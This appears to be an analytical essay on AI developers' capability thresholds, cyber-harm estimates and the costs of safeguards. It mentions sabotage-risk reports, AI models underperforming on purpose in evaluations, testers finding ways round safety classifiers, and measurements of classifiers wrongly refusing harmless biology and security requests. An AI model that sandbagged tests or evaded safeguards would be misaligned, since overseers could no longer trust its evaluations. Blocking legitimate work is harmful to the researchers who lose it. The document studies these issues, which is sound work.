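Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that these results fell short of the threshold but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have crossed it. A doctor who reads a T-score of −2.3 knows how much lower it would have to be for a diagnosis of osteoporosis. In Anthropic's case, the figure for working days saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but an outsider cannot tell whether the threshold is 20 days or 200, or depends on some other measure.

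### Two hacking results in April 2026

Cyber tests can measure something closer to the ability that a threshold describes. The UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

Of the two companies, only OpenAI had a cyber threshold that such a result could trigger. Anthropic's model did better, but under Anthropic's policy even ten successes out of ten would not have obliged the company to do anything. Anthropic still put cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5 in June, and when it released Fable 5.1 it set the blocks to stop some harmless requests as well, because the model's hacking ability had grown. But it made those decisions case by case, so outsiders could not have predicted them from the policy or checked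 them against it.

Completed runs can also rise very quickly. An attack with 32 steps succeeds only if every step does, so a small improvement in each step has a large effect on the whole. If every step is equally hard, then:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

In this simple model, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview is about three percentage points per step. A developer that counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes for several generations and then a sudden jump. Counting how many steps a model completes would give an earlier warning.

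Anterola and colleagues describe the test as the best public evidence on this kind of ability, but not as a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. For example, every run starts from the same point of entry, while a real attacker must first find a way in.

### How many successes should count

Ten runs are also very few. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result:

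| Successes in 10 runs | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 45% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 4 | 12% | 74% |
| 6 | 26% | 88% |

The intervals for two and six successes overlap a great deal. If GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were equally good at the task, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

One proposed rule tries to allow for this by triggering safeguards when the lower bound on completed attacks is above zero. It sounds as though it would demand strong evidence. For a single success in n runs, however, the bound is

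lower bound = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With ten runs this comes to about 0.0025. It is above zero for any number of runs, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a true success rate of zero. The rule therefore means acting after one success, so the statistical calculation is unnecessary.

A rule triggered by a single success also gives developers a reason to test less. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs, but a 63% chance in 100 runs. Two developers with identical models could get opposite results because one ran the test more times.

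Acting after one success may still be sensible if attackers can keep trying. If attempts are independent and failures don't alert the target, a model that succeeds in a fifth of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But a developer who uses this reasoning should set a minimum success rate and a minimum number of runs, and explain both. For example, requiring a lower bound on the success rate above 10% would mean at least four successes in ten runs, which Claude Mythos Preview achieved and GPT-5.5 did not.

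A developer who has to show that a model is safe would look at the upper bound instead. No successes in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%. Getting the upper bound below 1% would take nearly 370 runs with no successes. Ten runs can therefore show that a model has some ability to complete the attack, but are far too few to rule that ability out.

### The threshold for automated AI research

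Anthropic has revised one threshold more than any other. It concerns AI models that do the work of AI researchers, which could speed up AI development so much that every other dangerous ability arrives sooner. Changes to it appear in five of the eight revisions the company made to its policy between September 2023 and July 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
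| March 2025 | It splits this into two levels, one for automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| February 2026 | It rewrites the policy and refers to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | It clarifies that progress itself must double, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| July 2026 | It clarifies that progress must be faster than before, and that being faster than it would have been without AI is not enough |

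The entry-level threshold became hard to apply once models approached it. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this possibility out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already taken a practical step around this problem by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

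The current policy has no entry-level test. A separate threshold now covers models that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, and it seems to serve much of the same purpose. The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

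In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much compute and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace of progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Anthropic compares this pace with the fastest it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily be enough, because doubling research effort does not always double the results.

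The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without help from AI, perhaps because extra compute had become scarce, but automated research doubled it back to where it was. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not apply. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and it reasons that a steady pace is some evidence that progress will stay steady. The drawback is that an AI could be doing a large part of a company's research while the threshold officially remained unmet. If the shortage of compute then ended, progress could speed up abruptly.

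### Met by expectation

In its August 2026 risk report, a published argument about how much risk its models pose, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the unredacted report, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

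The difference between 1.97 and 2 has even less practical meaning than the difference between T-scores of −2.4 and −2.6, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%. According to Mowshowitz, METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated a factor of about 1.9 that could be as high as 3. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same study and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

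Anthropic changed its position within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires filing a prospectus that warns investors about risks. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In that version it also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

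On 9 November Anthropic released its newest models, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card for Mythos 5.2 states that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic says that the company has met the threshold. It bases this on how fast its work is advancing overall and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of its current ones.

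Zinner points out that the two documents can both be right, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The policy also allows for this, since it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Mowshowitz accepted the system card's conclusion on biological weapons but rejected its conclusion on research, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

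A good argument for letting expectations count toward a threshold is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind a model is finished, so a company that waited for them could be months late in strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic had just told investors that it had missed an acceleration before. But if a company can meet a threshold by forecast, outsiders can no longer check a score to see whether it has done so. In the prospectus, Anthropic does not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and it has kept some of its forecasts private.

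It is also unclear what the November decision requires Anthropic to do. In its policy, the company presents the measures for this threshold as plans and goals. They are ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development for other AI systems to search for signs of trouble, and internal testers who find more ways round its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do.

Anthropic also makes a stronger commitment that depends on its competitors. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. When a decision is based on unnamed future models, it is unclear whether the "very soon" condition has been met. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating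 the implications.

### Why developers still need thresholds

Anthropic's experience before May 2025 is the best evidence for keeping thresholds, even blurred ones, rather than judging each model on its merits. The company says its policy made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which pushed a growing organisation to build them in time. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous content about weapons. Such a system takes months to build and test, so a company that began only after a risk estimate came back high would have to release the model unprotected or delay it until the safeguards were ready.

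This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, and the company might have built the classifiers without it. But the account is more credible because the company also lists what failed. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but found that its case to others was weak because it was unsure whether its models had crossed one.

Companies also have a strong incentive to judge a model's risks acceptable once it is ready to sell. A threshold written a year earlier makes that harder, but less so if the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. Some of Anthropic's changes fixed real ambiguities, and it publishes a log of its changes so outsiders can see when a threshold has been revised. The company says it will try to avoid making its safety goals less ambitious merely because it can't meet them, but its February 2026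 rewrite dropped the promise to apply safeguards regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

Within months of Anthropic's first policy on capability thresholds, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU later began to require developers to publish them. But the frameworks remain hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues warn that because nobody can check one company's threshold against another's, a company can release a model quickly and widely while claiming to meet much the same safety commitments as its rivals. Those rivals then have a reason to loosen their own thresholds.

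Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which any company could exceed. The T-score gave bone medicine something similar. For automated research, they think a measure based on the rate of AI progress could already cover all three companies' wording. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For cyberattacks, they would set the minimum by estimating the extra harm a model causes each year.

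## Estimating the harm a release would add

Anterola and colleagues took the idea of setting capability thresholds by estimated harm from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. That paper proposed using limits on risk only to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable in 2024.

Other industries already have such limits. The US aviation regulator says failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Most industries compare their risk estimates directly with their limits. US nuclear regulators also use their limits to decide which safety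 measures to require, which is closer to the plan for AI.

Koessler and colleagues thought that a written limit on harm, like a capability threshold, makes it harder for a developer to accept whatever risk its new model turns out to pose. It also lets the developer switch to better safeguards as they appear, because it doesn't specify any. However, it gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate of harm. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do when the estimate is very uncertain. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators had the most legitimate claim to make those choices. They thought an estimate should inform a release decision but not determine it.

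Progress since then has been slow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little research that explicitly estimated risk, and little guidance on presenting such estimates without hiding the uncertainty behind a single score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, names a few publications that later work can build on. Two of them come from the research group SaferAI, and Anterola and colleagues use both.

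### Six steps to an estimate

The first of the two, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, sets out six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Estimate how each quantity changes as the test results improve.
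6. Combine the estimates into a total for each scenario.

The second applies the method to cyberattacks. In it, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used four quantities for each scenario:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that each attempt succeeds × damage per success

Because the four quantities are multiplied together, a model that raised each by 25% would more than double the harm. Errors multiply too, so if every estimate were double the true value, the estimated harm would be 16 times the true value.

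The first step is to narrow down the scenarios. Types of attacker, target and attack can be combined into 560 scenarios, of which the cyber study kept nine, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Murray and colleagues dropped combinations that were unrealistic, duplicated others, or seemed unlikely to change much with AI. They also favoured kinds of attack that were already common, so the method could miss new ones.

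In the second step, a more detailed model asks experts for narrower quantities, which are easier to estimate, and shows which stage of an attack holds attackers back. But each expert may imagine a different way of completing each stage, so the combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

The baseline in the third step comes from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist checks it. To test this kind of check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This shows that a specialist can spot a false estimate, but one reviewer's response is weak evidence that the other nine were right.

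For the fourth step, the cyber study used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. A benchmark is useful here only while the best models still fail many of its tasks, because otherwise its scores can't distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Cybench met that condition in 2025, but by July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of it, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it. It stopped being useful as an indicator in less than a year, whereas doctors have used the same T-score for three decades.

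### Asking the experts

No one has data on how much damage attackers would do with a model that can solve a given puzzle, so the fifth step relies on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals hold a small company's data to ransom.

The experts saw five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined a model that could reliably do it and every easier one but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated what each quantity in the scenario would be if attackers had that model. With ten quantities and five tasks, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates.

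Each set had four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert was that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. Asking for confidence separately helps reduce overconfidence. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their answers in a workshop run by skilled forecasters, and then gave a second set of estimates. The procedure is called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

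Murray and colleagues fitted curves to each expert's answers, showing how likely the expert thought each value was. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew one value from each of that expert's curves and multiplied them. Repeating this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) produces a range of totals. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's assumptions together, and disagreement between experts widens the range. Averaging the experts' best guesses would give the wrong total, because people tend to report the most likely value, which is lower than the average when there is a small chance of enormous damage.

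The experts disagreed far more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For those quantities, they also disagreed more as the tasks got harder. Some appeared to make mistakes. One estimated that a quantity would be a third of the baseline provided when AI was used, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

Murray and colleagues also tested how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert should usually give a wider range when their best guess is far from everyone else's. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. So a narrow range from one of these experts is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

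Nine scenarios would have needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers had an AI model make them, playing five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its other quantities were up to 70% lower. Although most of the inputs were close, the increase in total harm that the model predicted could be less than a tenth of the human figure.

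According to these simulated experts, the best AI models of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The fall in the other two is partly an artefact of the simulated experts sometimes giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut out the small chance of very large losses and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so other experts could say which ones they thought were wrong.

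### What a Bayesian network adds

Multiplying quantities like this can give a badly wrong result if they depend on one another. Suppose an attack has two stages and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each stage 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% at each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives an overall success rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, because most attackers who get through the first stage are skilled and therefore likely to get through the second.

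A Bayesian network deals with this by recording which quantities affect which. It is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second depends on the first. Each point has a set of probabilities for every combination of values that the points leading to it can take. In the example, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to both stages.

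The network can also revise its estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model would greatly help an unskilled attacker. They have a test that such a model would pass 90% of the time and a harmless one 30% of the time. If the model passes, then:

chance that it would greatly help = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

A simple pass-or-fail threshold would now classify the model as dangerous. In the network, the estimated chance that the model is dangerous more than doubles but stays below half, because harmless models often pass this test too. The network then uses the new figure to update the estimated harm.

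*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks partly because companies' thresholds sort models into only two groups, risky and safe. A network can combine test results, crime data and expert opinion, with more weight on the better evidence. Users can change one input at a time to see which matters most, or start from a bad outcome and trace its most likely causes. Researchers have used such networks to study rare disasters, including ship collisions and chains of accidents at chemical plants.

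But a network can't make up for bad inputs. Security companies, which publish much of the data on cybercrime, may exaggerate threats that their products address. Someone also has to update the diagram as attackers change their methods. The Berkeley researchers suggest checking a network by giving it only the evidence from before a known AI-assisted attack and seeing whether it predicts the attack. They illustrate their approach with phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money) but do not propose a threshold.

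Even the SaferAI network leaves out important links. More criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues did not model this effect. They also left out the chance that tests understate what a model can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose. Understated test results would lower every estimate at once, and they expect this would matter more than any other uncertainty in the network. They warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and that it does not give a total for all scenarios.

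### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues did attempt a total for cybercrime. They used a simpler version of the same method, without the expert panel or the simulation. For each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI. Anterola and colleagues divided this total among ten kinds of attack and estimated how many extra attempts there would be if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

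For phishing and account theft, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and do $10,000 of harm each. That comes to $80 billion. They assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of these would succeed. The added harm is therefore 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Doing the same for the other nine gives these totals:

| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Yearly harm added by AI |
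|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, business email fraud, ransomware against small companies | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and on software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| All | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

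About 73% of the added harm comes from the first row, which is mostly common crime that takes little skill. The most sophisticated attacks add almost nothing, because Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would encourage less skilled people to try them and that nearly all of these attempts would fail.

They then multiplied the added harm by an exposure factor, the share of the danger that remains under a given release condition. The factor is 1 for public access. For any other condition, it depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they work and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. Suppose that 10% of attackers get access, can use half of the model's ability, work at half speed and escape detection half the time. Without leaks, the factor would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%.

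The results depend on both the release condition and the baseline, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion:

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | Added harm if it is $500 billion | Added harm if it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
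| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

For vetted users, the factor is lowest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and highest for governments, which can pose as legitimate customers.

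Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion a year. To bring the estimate below that, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. The target would be 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest.

### How far the estimate holds

The most robust conclusion is that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, because it holds across the whole range of baselines. The numbers of extra attempts are guesses, but with the central baseline they would have to be 68 times too high for the true total to be $1 billion. Phishing attempts, for example, would have to rise by only 0.3% instead of 20%.

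The guesses could also be too low. The calculation assumes that existing attempts stay the same, so they cancel out in the subtraction. But criminals who already send phishing messages can use AI too. If every attempt in the table's first two rows succeeded as often as the extra ones, the total would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out the model's value to defenders, who can use it to find and fix flaws or detect attacks. Anterola and colleagues tried reducing the added harm from common crime to allow for this. A 50% reduction lowers the total to $43.1 billion. Removing the added harm from common crime entirely still leaves $18.25 billion, or $3.65 billion with the lowest baseline.

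But AI could also help defenders prevent crimes that would have happened without it. Preventing 14% of the $500 billion baseline would cancel out the $67.9 billion. The estimate is therefore evidence of how much harm attackers would do with a public model, but not of whether releasing the model would increase cybercrime overall.

The conclusion that vetted access is acceptable is much less certain. Its estimated added harm of $0.32 billion is below the $1 billion limit, but the exposure factors are the researchers' own guesses. If the true factors were a little over three times as high, vetted access would exceed the limit too, and with the highest baseline, 1.6 times would be enough. Anterola and colleagues treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would have to measure how often criminals pass identity checks, take over approved accounts or get round the filters. The factors for safety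 filters are just as uncertain. Filters that removed 90% of exposure would leave $6.8 billion of added harm, well below the $39.3 billion in the table but still above the limit.

The $67.9 billion figure is also unreliable. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, so the 73% share for common crime reflects their choices more than any evidence. They also don't reconcile two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds. They used 60%, based on the simulated network attack. Multiplying the SaferAI study's success rates for the separate stages gives 8.4%, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

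### What the estimate implies for a threshold

The comparison with $1 billion a year is also questionable. Anterola and colleagues took the figure from California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Their total comes mostly from small crimes. In their figures, only the attacks in the table's last row do more than $1 billion of harm each on average, and public access would add about one such successful attack every 380 years. The success rates behind this estimate are among the least certain numbers in the model. Still, a regulator worried about catastrophes and one worried about fraud could disagree about whether the same estimate of total harm was too high.

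The estimate is also not much use for deciding which models need stronger safeguards. Even a model that never completed the simulated network attack would add $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access, about 50 times the limit, because the assumptions about common crime stay the same. NICE's 1% level for bone drugs had a similar problem.

Part of the reason is that Anterola and colleagues compare each model with a world without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, including other developers' models. If criminals can already use models that would add $49.9 billion, a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds the remaining $18 billion. Exposure would then have to fall to 5.6% of public access instead of 1.5%.

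This marginal figure is less certain than the total because it depends entirely on attacks on large companies. With the lower success rate of 8.4%, it falls to about $2.5 billion. If the baseline is also at the bottom of its range, it falls to $0.5 billion, and public access would be within the limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that basing decisions on marginal risk can make an intolerable level of risk seem normal when each new model is compared with earlier ones. Anthropic avoids this problem by using the models of 2023 as a fixed comparison.

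Anterola and colleagues chose their capability threshold without using the dollar estimate. They propose the rule discussed earlier, under which a model meets the threshold if it completes the simulated network attack once, because no model had done this before 2026. They say the rule would stand even if the harm figures changed. The estimate is more useful for comparing release conditions. It gives developers and auditors a list of things to measure, and it shows that a safeguard that halves exposure may be far from enough.

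### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no usable record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts could still estimate each quantity, but nobody could check their estimates against real attacks.

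Researchers also lack a good indicator of how much a model would help. For cyberattacks, they have the simulated network, but Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, leaves room for models to improve and has been accepted by several organisations. The knowledge tests that models already pass are not a substitute. A group led by FAR.AI, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling, is working on ways to collect the missing estimates from experts.

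## Counting what unneeded AI safeguards cost

The action-level formula also needs a figure for C, the cost of the safeguard itself. Several groups share that cost:

- Legitimate users get a refusal, or an answer from a weaker model.
- Biologists, doctors and security staff lose time on work that might itself prevent harm.
- The developer pays for extra computing and may pass the cost on to customers.
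- Everyone who would have used a model has to wait if the developer delays its release.
- Users lose privacy when the developer checks their identity or stores their conversations.

Developers publish figures mainly for refusals and computing. Most of the evidence on the other costs comes from complaints.

### Refusals and computing

Anthropic has measured how often several generations of its classifiers refuse requests and how much computing they add. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless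 requests and about 1% extra computing for the generation that followed.

The newer system uses less computing because it works in two stages. A simple probe checks every exchange using calculations the model has already made, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds a little computing instead of causing a refusal.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but it measured the two figures differently. The first amounts to about 19 conversations in a small sample. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems by their refusals of real users' requests:

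| System | Refusal rate | Extra computing (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, which checks requests and answers separately | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Final version, with the probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

In this comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The final version refuses about 1,400 more requests in every 10 million than the two-stage version, but it needs far less computing and testers found fewer weaknesses in it. That last advantage is uncertain because it is based on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts.

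A low refusal rate can also mean that a model has hardly any safeguards. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology research prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and dual-use topics (those with both helpful and harmful applications). Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The study also included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those. Ranking models only by how rarely they refuse would have counted these failures in their favor.

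### Biologists and security researchers

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that the classifiers would pass requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both justified and unjustified interventions, although a security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief UK called it a 5% false-positive rate. The specialist's own tests triggered the safeguards much more often, sometimes with routine terms such as CVE, the label for publicly catalogued software flaws. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the security publication CSO, in a report carried by longform.social, that his routine work on incident response and forensics had also triggered the safeguards.

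Biologists had more to complain about, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. Silicon Canals reported that the classifiers diverted the question "What are mitochondria" and others about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, said they also diverted a session where the only input was "Hello", possibly because the classifiers check more than the user's message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory.

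Anthropic has since reduced both kinds of false alarm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new biology classifier cut interventions by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. But Fable 5 still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic admits that harmful and useful research can look alike in these fields, and gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

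*Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool, partly because the company now lets the public use the model to find software flaws. It also includes a rare direct measurement of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, because a weaker model finished the task when Fable's safeguards intervened.

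In Cremieux Recueil's *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an anonymous biologist argued that all technology has harmful uses, so Anthropic should have to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. Anthropic answers that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. That is a reason for some safeguard, but it doesn't explain why the safeguard had to cover mitochondria. Anthropic's later fix suggests that, with more time, the company could have avoided much of the early blocking.

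### Delay and lost privacy

Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. It released the model with crude ones instead, so most users got it in June while people with ordinary biology questions waited until August. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the release by moving them from other teams.

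Monitoring burdens even users who never see a refusal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts promised it would keep none. A business that had made the same promise to its own clients would have had to break it or give up the model. As with biology, a less burdensome safeguard came a few months later. In September Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without this storage, and it is replacing the policy with a system in which customers hold the data themselves and, by default, do any human review.

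Identity checks raise similar concerns. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that Anthropic could store a scan of a government ID, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. A leak would harm people who had never asked for anything dangerous.

### Legitimate requests blocked for each harmful one

The counterpart of the number needed to treat is the number of legitimate requests that a filter blocks for each harmful one it stops:

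blocked per harmful request stopped = (legitimate requests × share wrongly blocked) ÷ (harmful requests × share caught)

In an invented case, users make 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 50,000 (0.5%) of the 9,999,900 legitimate ones. It therefore blocks about 526 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. Cutting the share wrongly blocked to 0.05%, the rate Anthropic gives for its newer classifiers, would reduce the ratio to about 53, as would a tenfold increase in the number of harmful requests.

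Whether 526 wrongly blocked requests for each harmful one stopped is too many depends on what each mistake costs and how much damage each success prevents. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a wrongly blocked request wastes $2 of someone's time. Stopping a harmful request then costs about $1,050. If one harmful request in 100,000 would lead to an attack that does $1 billion of damage, stopping a harmful request prevents $10,000 of damage on average, almost ten times the cost. If the harmful requests are petty frauds that do $100 of damage each, the filter costs far more than the damage it prevents.

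A filter's average cost per catch can be acceptable even when making the filter stricter isn't worthwhile. Suppose the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99 harmful requests instead of 95 but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It then makes 150,000 more mistakes to catch four more harmful requests, or 37,500 mistakes per extra catch. At $2 a mistake, each extra catch costs $75,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected harm. The stricter setting would be overtreatment, although the original filter was well worth having.

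Blocking a harmful request also doesn't always prevent the harm. If nine in ten people whose harmful requests the filter blocks could get the same help from another model, it blocks 5,263 legitimate requests for each harm it prevents. Blocking those legitimate requests costs about $10,500, slightly more than the $10,000 saved by preventing the harm.

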